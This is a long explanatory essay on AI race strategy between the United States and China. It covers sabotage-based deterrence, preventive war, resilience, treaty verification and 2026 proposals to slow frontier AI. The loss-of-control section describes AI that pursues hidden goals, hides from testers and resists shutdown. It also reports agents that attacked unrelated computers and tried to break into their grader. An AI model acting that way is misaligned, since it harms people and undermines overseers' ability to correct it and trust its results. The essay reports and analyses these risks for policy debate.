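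Jason Ross Arnold's critique, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), focuses on the difficulty of observing rivals' progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they blame the race itself. They argue that frightened governments would attack on bad information with or without a doctrine, and that MAIM at least gives them talks, inspections and intermediate steps. They also think a vague red line can work. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no state has taken down the American power grid.

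Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspection. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't make a precise threat without a red line it can monitor, and it needs inspection to monitor one. It could avoid the problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would amount to blackmail over suspicions it could not confirm. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a refusal to allow inspection as evidence in itself. That makes sense if an innocent state has little to hide, but a state might also refuse because inspectors could steal its algorithms or map its data centres for a later strike.

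If a recursion took only days or weeks, rivals would have too little time to act even if they could see the line being crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years. A few months would be enough for a government that trusted its spies and had already prepared its cyber operation, but hardly enough for one that first had to settle whether the reports were true. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a recursion proved too fast, inspection could support an earlier line with more room for error.

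### What sabotage could stop

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a rival's project. Developers monitor training closely, so they may notice interference and return to the last good saved copy. He cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, which probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. Chips with different designs and owners would be harder to attack together. In the tabletop exercises he took part in, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He admits that this is a small sample, and players may have followed the designers' assumptions about what sabotage can do.

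Physical attack has a similar problem. In a 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr rejected the threat as not credible. Mazarr has since restated their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground.

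MAIM's defenders answer that frontier projects still depend on a few enormous sites, and that burying or scattering them would take time and money from research. They are probably right about training the largest models. But recursive self-improvement would partly involve running many copies of an existing model, and those copies could be spread more widely. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that a state could threaten any rival that started a large underground data centre. That would mean threatening force over a construction site, long before anyone had automated AI research there.

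How much delay matters depends on how much a state values winning. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that halts its programme for fear of sabotage loses the programme, just as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well try. As an invented example, suppose the programme costs $1 trillion and the government values winning at $50 trillion. If sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, the remaining chance of winning is worth $5 trillion on average. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 98% of the time to make the attempt not worthwhile. If the saboteur could also inflict $10 trillion of other damage whenever it stopped the programme, a success rate of about 82% would be enough. A cautious government would be deterred by lower success rates than these averages suggest. Still, the example shows why a threat only to the project may be too weak when leaders believe the prize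 is the world, and why saboteurs would be tempted to threaten much more than the project.

Theorists distinguish deterrence by denial, the threat to make a project fail, from deterrence by punishment, the threat of further harm. Abecassis notes that strategists usually regard denial as the steadier of the two. To work, MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, which carries a much greater risk of war.

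Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) need not stop a determined rival to be useful. The threat could steer the rival away from a recursion and towards safer methods, and the rival would have to spend resources on protection even if no attack came. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know what they faced. This claim is more modest than the name suggests, since it treats sabotage as a way to slow and shape a race that may continue. Under such a threat, a defence build-up would produce less research per dollar and hide more of it.

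### Attacking a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that other states could deter the sabotage. The 2018 American nuclear posture review said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data centre would be graver still. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, especially if they were unsure that superintelligence would bring domination. Hendrycks and Khoja's essay cites the same American warning as proof that an ambiguous threat can deter. If the warning does deter, it also protects American AI projects from the sabotage on which MAIM relies.

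Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. They write that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that governments that grasp the stakes may come to regard a race for superintelligence as close to an act of war. But Wildeford and Delaney describe how large the change would have to be. Training AI is now normal business and bombing a data centre is unthinkable, and states would have to come to accept the bombing as self-defence. A state that acted before others accepted this would look like the aggressor.

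The two sides also disagree about the lessons of nuclear peace. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that Cold War deterrence rested on each superpower's ability to strike back, whereas MAIM relies on striking first. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side searched the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough and interpreted them in the worst light. A government that expected an attack on its unfinished system would also have reason to finish it quickly. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a bleaker argument that the fear of coming second drives both powers to launch AI they know to be unsafe, and that deterrence cannot help.

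### How likely is a preventive attack?

The proposal treats a violent response to a bid for monopoly as close to inevitable, but Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rated the probability of war as low in absolute terms. They assumed that AGI would arrive rapidly, set out the variables that push leaders towards preventive war, and applied them to three scenarios. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

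The second finding matters for MAIM because its defenders write mostly about sabotage by a state that has fallen behind. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leading state is more likely to attack. A state that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose, and its AI might help the attack succeed, while a state without AGI would have to strike a stronger opponent over a danger it could not measure. Sabotage by the leader would resemble the bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to prevent.

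The risk of a preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe. RAND issued the same analysis as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, drew from it the lesson that explaining powerful AI to policymakers is the obvious thing to do, but the leaders who take it seriously are the ones who might consider an attack. A RAND abstract that an Argentine university posted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make preventive action more tempting, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large or how near the danger is.

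Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, put Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme on the likelihood of preventive conflict and Burdette's work at the other. Their own account helps explain the low estimate. To attack the United States, a rival would need some confidence that AI can yield a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If a government gave each of these an even chance, and they were independent, it would put the danger at one in eight, which it would then have to weigh against the risk of nuclear war. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney tested MAIM's premises one at a time. He gave about 70% to the first, which concerns how China would come to see an American lead, because he expects Chinese awareness to grow as AI advances. He thought talk of decisive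 advantages might still strike the Chinese establishment as too futuristic.

So far neither the American nor the Chinese government seems close to starting a war over AI. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. But even a low probability of war between nuclear powers is worrying, and this one depends on beliefs that a single striking AI demonstration could change.

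### Taiwan

Taiwan is the place where these pressures are most likely to combine with an older dispute. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, so seizing, blockading or destroying them would slow data-centre construction almost everywhere. China claims the island, and the United States is deliberately unclear about whether it would fight to defend it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the zero-sum view of AI now common in Washington increases the risk of conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan.

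A state that wanted to slow an American build-up could blockade Taiwan. This would cut off the supply of new chips without touching American soil, so it would carry less risk of nuclear retaliation than an attack on data centres in Virginia or Texas. But a blockade would be slow and very costly. Chips already in service would go on working, so it would be a poor way to stop recursive self-improvement that had already begun. It might look more useful to a government that foresaw an American lead several years in advance.

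The US and China could also do damage by confusing the dispute over Taiwan's sovereignty with the one over AI. Washington might see a blockade over sovereignty as the first move against its AI programme, and Beijing might see American efforts to defend Taiwan, or to move chip production away from it, as preparation for an AI monopoly.

Abecassis would set the threshold for deterrence earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because factories and large computing sites are easier to watch than research. But deterrence would then prevent advanced AI altogether, instead of policing only its final stage, and would delay some of its benefits. It would also bring the threshold nearer to Taiwan. Eliezer Yudkowsky took this approach in 2023, when he called for a moratorium whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

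### Withstanding a rival's lead

Others at RAND think the United States should make itself hard to harm and leave rivals' projects alone. Mazarr doubts that the sudden leap MAIM is designed to stop will happen. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields and by several technical routes. Discoveries will still need testing, and factories will still need building. On this view, no single moment would promise total power and so call for a strike. He expects separate dangers that accumulate, such as an engineered pathogen, an attack on a power grid or an AI system that causes harm on its own.

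Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather the best possible intelligence on the other's progress, and the United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, the United States would prepare to absorb shocks by dispersing, concealing and defending its data centres, strengthening cybersecurity and infrastructure, and training people to cope with disruption. An attacker would then have no hope of a clean victory, and Mazarr thinks the nuclear peace worked the same way.

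Mazarr's optimism depends heavily on progress being gradual. If research sped up as Shulman and Armstrong described, a thousand steps could still fit into a few months. He concedes that leaders who expected a sudden jump might act rashly even if none was coming, and thinks his measures would soften such a crisis. Resilience would help either way, but he gives less reason to think it would be enough against a rival whose weapons had jumped decades ahead.

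Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose something similar. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces, so that aggression would not be worthwhile. Their goal is for the United States to avoid disaster whatever path AGI takes and to keep its choices open afterwards, not to win the race or slow it.

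Brian Jackson, writing for RAND in July 2026, thinks resilience could also be a competitive strength. He divides the AI contest into five races, one of them to manage large-scale AI risk. If damaging incidents become common, a country that copes well with them might lose the race to advanced AI and still pull ahead later.

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, of September 2026, is broader. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it as advice to spend money now so that the United States can change course later. The money would go on safety research, preparing society for disruption, overhauling the security services, emergency plans, and tools to see what AI systems can do at home and abroad and to check compliance with possible agreements. RAND does not choose a single course because the right one depends on five things that nobody yet knows.

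| Uncertainty | What nobody yet knows | How the answer changes policy |
|---|---|---|
| Danger proximity | When AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits | If soon, buy time and build defences; if not, or if people would be in more danger without advanced AI, moving faster makes more sense |
| Coexistence feasibility | Whether people and advanced AI can reach a stable balance | If they can, build and deploy it; if not, restrain it or find other ways to protect civilisation |
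| Restraint feasibility | Whether people can cooperate to hold AI back | If they can, agreements become possible; if not, restraint requires coercion |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Whether one actor can gain a commanding lead | If so, and the United States could keep it, acting alone may be sensible; if not, nobody can dictate terms |
| Suppression feasibility | Whether technology controls can hold down AI programmes at home or abroad | If they can, deterrence is possible; if not, some developers will press on while others hold back |

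RAND sets out seven model strategies for different combinations of answers, from American dominance, through development shared with China, to remote settlements that could survive if everything else failed. Its version of deterrence is stricter than MAIM. The United States would stop its own frontier work above set thresholds and use every instrument of national power to keep foreign programmes from crossing them, destroying those programmes if necessary. A government that followed this policy could hardly be accused of using sabotage to protect its own lead, but it would give up that lead. The table also shows that MAIM works only if a commanding lead is possible, since otherwise nobody would have reason to sabotage, and if suppression is effective.

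Clark thinks that current American policy is closest to RAND's "acceleration" strategy, which relies on markets and competition to produce safety along the way. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Freedom of Action would also invest in safety, but some of the options it preserves conflict with one another. China might be slow to discuss limits with a government that was visibly keeping the option of dominance open in case the talks failed.

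### Would resilience look defensive?

Some resilience measures, such as vaccine stocks, backup power, secure hospitals and well-patched software, do little for a state that wants to dominate others, so rivals have no strong reason to fear them. But protecting AI itself could alarm rivals. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, scatter and fortify its AI infrastructure so that nobody can launch a disabling strike. Under MAIM, states should avoid hardening that could look like a drastic escalation, and Hendrycks and Khoja would take it as confirmation of hostile intent if a rival insisted on hardening its project despite warnings and offers to talk. If the American government followed Mazarr and China's government reasoned like Hendrycks, the United States would signal hostile intent without meaning to.

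Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy for a United States that refuses to accept MAIM. The country would fortify its data centres, make its progress hard for rivals to judge and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They warn of the strategy's risks more than they recommend it, but they note that it keeps open the chance of a decisive American victory. Its dispersed and buried data centres would look the same by satellite as those of a country that only wanted to be safe, so a rival could reasonably mistake one for the other.

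The comparison with nuclear submarines is also weaker than it seems, because hiding a submarine protects a finished weapon without making it more powerful, while burying a data centre protects the place where the next, stronger AI gets built. Frelinger and Mueller's plan to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces raises the same worry as a missile shield. Mazarr's plan to keep investing so as not to fall behind would look like racing to Beijing, whatever Washington called it.

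Reassurance might close part of the gap. Mazarr pairs his defences with public promises and transparency, though transparency conflicts with concealment. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make a promise believable. Promises are weak because power could shift so much that a penalty that seems heavy today would be trivial to a country with superintelligence. Leaders and their aims also change, so a rival that trusted the present government might fear the next one. Governments usually make their promises believable by accepting a loss that a deceiver would avoid, but a patient aggressor might accept almost any loss for a decisive advantage.

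Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival is unsure whether such an advantage is possible or whether the United States wants to use it. A modest rise in the rival's confidence might be enough to keep it from attacking, and that confidence might need to last only until the rival caught up. The United States has made such choices before, at times designing its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of for the ability to win a nuclear war. For AI, they suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave. They also look for actions that would make an attack on rivals' survival difficult or impossible.

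Private companies complicate the signals a government sends to its rivals. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the achievement as a measure of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. A government could confine its own AI programme to hospitals and power grids and still alarm its rivals because of the systems that companies on its territory were training.

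A rival could learn most about a state's intentions from how it spent its money. Spending on public health and infrastructure, with data centres open to view, would support the state's claim that it wanted only safety, while hidden sites and a growing stock of chips would undermine it. A resilience programme that bought many chips, even if only to keep up with rivals, might also hasten an intelligence explosion nearly as much as an open race.

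## The case that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept what advocates of racing believe about superintelligence and argue that, if those beliefs are true, a race is ruinous for the states that run it. Most other critics of the race doubt that the prize is real or that rivals are chasing it. By Katzke and Futerman's argument, a defence build-up would endanger the government that ordered it even if it produced exactly the system the government wanted.

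### What follows from the racers' own assumptions

The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that governments act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. A state would have little to win if the first assumption were false, and no reason to expect a rival to compete if the second were. Katzke and Futerman ask what would happen if both were true, without defending either.

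One likely result of racing is war. A nuclear-armed rival might decide that a limited attack on an unfinished American project, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, was less dangerous than waiting, for the same reasons that lead MAIM's proponents to expect sabotage. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing either. The project might stay secret, but its construction sites, energy use, supply chains and hiring would probably reveal it. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that nobody had time for safety.

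Better security would not solve the problem. Rivals would keep pace if they could still steal the work, and would have more reason to attack if they could not. Sealing the project off would also concentrate it in fewer places, making it easier to destroy, and might drive away some of the best researchers.

Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage, though they do not estimate how likely. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten the state that built it. And for a lead to become decisive, the leader's AI would have to improve too fast for other states with their own AI to keep up. At that speed, methods of control that worked on one generation might fail several generations later, and researchers would have little time to replace them.

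Even a state that avoided war and kept control of its AI would face a third danger, at home. Whoever could use the system to overpower China, whether a company, the head of the project or part of the security services, could also use it to overpower Congress and the courts. People expect a good soldier to refuse an illegal order, and an AI with this much power would need similar principles. Working those out takes time and public argument, and a hurried, secret project would allow neither. If no institution could restrain such power, Katzke and Futerman write, the best available outcome might be "enlightened despotism", which would defeat the purpose of the race.

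A state would have to survive all three dangers to win. If, for illustration, it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, it would survive all three only about half the time.

### Which assumption would an advocate reject?

Aschenbrenner explicitly states the first assumption, so he could not easily give it up. But he could deny that every government comes to understand superintelligence at the same time. A state might race now because it expects its rival to take three years to understand superintelligence, and until then the rival has no reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman treat a rival's ignorance as a contradiction in the case for racing, but it could instead be a reason to race. However, a national crash programme is very likely to alert the rival. This objection is therefore stronger for a country that is ahead through ordinary commercial research than for one that starts a large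 defence build-up.

An advocate of racing could also doubt that a rival would risk war. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate supports this, and so does states' reluctance to strike a nuclear power. But an advocate who says a Chinese lead would threaten American survival has to explain why Chinese leaders would accept an American lead more calmly.

Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead would give the United States time to be careful about safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan needs several things to go right in turn. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting a safety regime, or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable harm. And its leaders would have to care enough about safety to give up some of their lead for it, a concern that Rendall and colleagues do not see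 in the Trump administration.

The strongest argument for racing is that a rival will build superintelligence anyway. Katzke and Futerman accept that danger to humanity would not be enough to restrain a self-interested state. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it would go ahead. An agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision, so it matters a great deal whether an agreement could do that.

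Their argument also allows for a state that seeks a general lead in technology but not a decisive advantage. The distinction is clear in theory, but a state would buy the same chips under either policy.

### Safety research in a hurry

Advocates of speed also reply that fast progress helps safety research, because researchers learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones and advanced AI could eventually do much of the safety work itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) answer this at length in *Against racing to AGI*. They use "racing" to mean acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, which leads a state to refuse any rule that would slow its own work.

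Much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous. These tests are of little use if a laboratory would press on whatever the results. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. A build-up could partly make up for this by supplying enough chips to run twice as many AIs doing safety research at once. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to pull people and machines towards making AI more capable, and nobody yet knows how much labour the safety problem needs.

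Even a complete technical solution would deal with only one of the five catastrophic risks they list, a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Whoever controlled obedient AI could still use it to dominate everyone else, and rivals could still start a preventive war. A series of smaller shocks might wear societies down until they collapsed, or people might hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors were doing so. The main defences against these other four dangers are laws, treaties and public debate, which more computing power does little to speed up.

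The case for racing also fails if there is an intelligence explosion. The explosion might give a state the enormous lead that advocates of racing want, but the state would have a decisive strategic advantage only if it still controlled its AI, and control is hardest to keep when progress is fastest.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless. They think no real government is certain to do so, and that a state that starts racing makes its rivals more likely to follow. Anyone who believes that China is already committed to racing will find this part of their argument unconvincing.

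### A danger without a close precedent

The same two philosophers joined the international relations scholar Matthew Rendall to set out three risks of an AI race. A state might be overtaken by its rival, trigger a war, or lose control of its own AI. Rulers have worried about the first two for as long as they have competed in arms. Rendall and colleagues consider the third new and potentially far worse.

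Unlike a warhead, a superintelligence could have goals, copy itself and work out how to stop its owner from shutting it down. Modern AI systems learn largely through rewards for the right behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Developers may therefore not discover what a system is pursuing until conditions change, especially since advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a superintelligence could harm people without hating them, simply by using up things they needed. Training AI to outwit a human enemy might increase the danger.

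Researchers still disagree about how likely this is. In the 2023 survey, 40% of them saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. The concern became less abstract in the summer of 2026, when a group of OpenAI's software agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them, as The New Indian Express described in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Poor supervision may have contributed as much as the agents' own aims, but a race is also likely to produce poor supervision.

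The nearest parallel is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had to consider whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. That danger, too, would have fallen on the builders as well as their enemies. But the physicists could calculate the answer, and the test confirmed it. AI developers face the question again with each more capable system, and the good behaviour of one system is little evidence that the next will be safe.

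Because this danger crosses borders, a state gains nothing from a rival's accident. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues similarly want governments to share methods of controlling AI, and think this could succeed even if attempts to limit AI failed. The drawback is that a method that makes AI obey its owners also makes it a more dependable weapon.

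### Restraint by agreement

If racing is as dangerous as these writers think, two governments that understood the danger would both prefer to hold back, and each would race only if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. They propose a treaty covering only projects to build superintelligence, because they think a treaty covering all AI development would be infeasible. Separate agreements could cover narrower systems, such as autonomous military drones.

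The best-known public demand for a halt is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under human control, and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern AI, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling by the institute in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The statement does not say how the ban would be enforced. A critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a one-sided ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China",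 where Alibaba's chief executive had announced a superintelligence plan worth more than $53 billion.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Abecassis works, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that tries to supply the missing mechanisms. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computation used to train any AI model at 10^24 arithmetic operations, well below most estimates for GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Developers would have to declare training runs above 10^22 operations. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading type in 2023, would have to keep it at a site open to monitoring. Members would track new chips and outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI.

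By rough arithmetic, 16 H100s running at typical efficiency would need about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, so a small business or university department could not break it by accident. A thousand H100s would need about a month. The institute's researchers believed the draft would have been enough at the time to prevent superintelligence, but warned that better methods could undermine it and that governments lacked the will to adopt it.

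Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe milder agreements, under which governments could require safety tests and watch for dangerous abilities without limiting what AI can do. These agreements would be easier to sign but would not stop the race.

### The calls of 2026 and Washington's answer

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who two years earlier had wanted democracies to use AI for military superiority, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, although progress would "still seem fast". His reasons, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the runaway OpenAI agents had shown what might go wrong. He feared that within 6 to 12 months stronger agents with similar faults could take over large numbers of computers and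 cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two would allow safety research to reduce the danger greatly.

Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress rather than a halt. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree these limits, for which they would need a waiver from competition law, and outside evaluators to work inside every leading laboratory with the same access as staff. Governments would then seek agreement with China in four stages, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a complete pause. Meanwhile, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China. The plan would slow the race between companies while trying to preserve an American lead over China, so Beijing had reason to see it as part of the race. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which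 called the proposal an attempt to maintain Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei, but the American government did not. WYSO reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) that President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, told companies that were frightened by their own models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of worrying about lawsuits. The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Sacks also accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hinder newer competitors, and that Trump called the fears a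 hoax.

Sacks had reason to question Anthropic's motives, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and would benefit from rules it could easily meet. But his advice does not help a company that fears being overtaken by a less careful one. Amodei asked for coordination because he thought one company acting voluntarily would not be enough.

Amodei proposed principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence itself and so encouraging others to do the same. At the end of the month Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to The Next Web, laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Their suggested measure was perplexity,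 which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that perplexity does not capture much of what makes a model capable, because developers can greatly improve a model with training other than text prediction.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a more diplomatic proposal on 30 November. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and hopes to use the position to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Its aims would be compatible with the milder agreements that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, but fall well short of a moratorium.

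### Would a rival cheat?

Any such agreement has to answer Johnson's objection. Aschenbrenner thought a treaty hopeless because a few months of cheating could be decisive. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government that really feared a race would have little reason to cheat, because cheating would restart it. They also think verification need not be close to perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than racing that a government should accept some doubt about whether the other side is complying.

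This reply depends on what leaders believe. A ruler who thought superintelligence would be easy to control and would bring victory would be tempted to exploit any gap in the inspections. In the autumn of 2026 the American president thought the danger was a hoax, and China's state press treated a proposal to slow down as a trick, so better monitoring would not by itself have brought the two countries to an agreement.

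The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to endanger the country inspected. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that control is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and the technology is not used throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and no economy depends on superintelligence, which does not yet exist. They suggest separating the sites that train such models from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other. But companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to serve customers. As The New Indian Express notes,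 a data centre training an AI model's successor looks from outside just like one answering users' questions.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres and roughly how many chips they could run | What the chips are doing, and small sites |
| Tracking chips from the factory | How much new computing power each country receives | Smuggled chips, older stock and undeclared factories |
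| Records kept by the chips themselves | Whether a site has trained a large model | Tampering, and chips without the feature |
| Inspectors or evaluators on site | What a laboratory is training and how it tests it | Places nobody has declared |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Hidden projects and forbidden research | Small, loyal teams |

The methods work best against the large training runs that push AI forward today. A run of 10^27 operations, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit, would occupy 100,000 H100s for most of a year and draw well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. Newer chips would shorten the run, but a site of that size would still be hard to hide. But a thousand chips draw little more than a megawatt, as many ordinary factories do, so satellites would not help find them and the agreement would depend on having tracked the chips.

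Better algorithms would gradually turn the easy case into the hard one. If they made training a thousand times more efficient, the hidden warehouse could do in a month what once took the giant data centre most of a year. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that such gains, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A moratorium would therefore need lower limits over time and inspections of more and more of the ordinary economy.

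Existing AI would be even harder to monitor. A government could stop all large training runs and still use the models it already had to look for better algorithms, on chips it was allowed to keep. Nothing visible from space would change. Amodei's proposed stages include a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on Cold War agreements on missile numbers. Satellites could count missile silos, but nobody has built an instrument that measures the rate of self-improvement from outside. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly argues that nobody can measure the frontier even from close up, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

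Earlier governments dealt with such gaps by banning only what they could detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. An AI treaty on the same principle would cap large data centres and training runs, and rely on whistleblowers, spies and resident inspectors for the rest. In October 2026, Anthropic decided to give staff of the evaluator METR employee-like access. This is a small trial of resident inspection, although it is easier to inspect a company that invites inspectors than a government that distrusts them.

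Violations also have to be detected early enough for rivals to respond. If a pause left data centres standing, a government that broke it could resume training within days, and its rivals would have to be ready to act as quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for punishing violations beyond severe economic sanctions. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of conflict might be enough to deter them, but relying on it would bring back the threats behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the risk of attacking over a mistaken report.

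## The case that the race is exaggerated, and what governments have done

People who want to win, deter or stop a race to superintelligence mostly assume that governments are already racing or soon will be. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, describes the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this from his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026).

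He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that rivalry between the two countries over AI was inevitable for now. But they argue that Beijing is not trying to reach AGI before Washington does, and that American companies are racing each other to AGI and citing China as the reason. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, likewise accepts that the competition and its risks are real. He questions whether reaching any particular point first would confer a permanent advantage, and fears that a strategy built on that idea could do more harm than the threat it addresses.

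### Who tells the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors have studied how technology companies used the race with China to get what they wanted from government. A 2026 Transformer article by one of them, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, gives the main examples. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill to require safety tests of powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned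 China more than 30 times and used it to argue for more data centres, more government purchases and looser copyright rules.

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". But in March he co-wrote the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which warned that rivals would sabotage any attempt to win outright.

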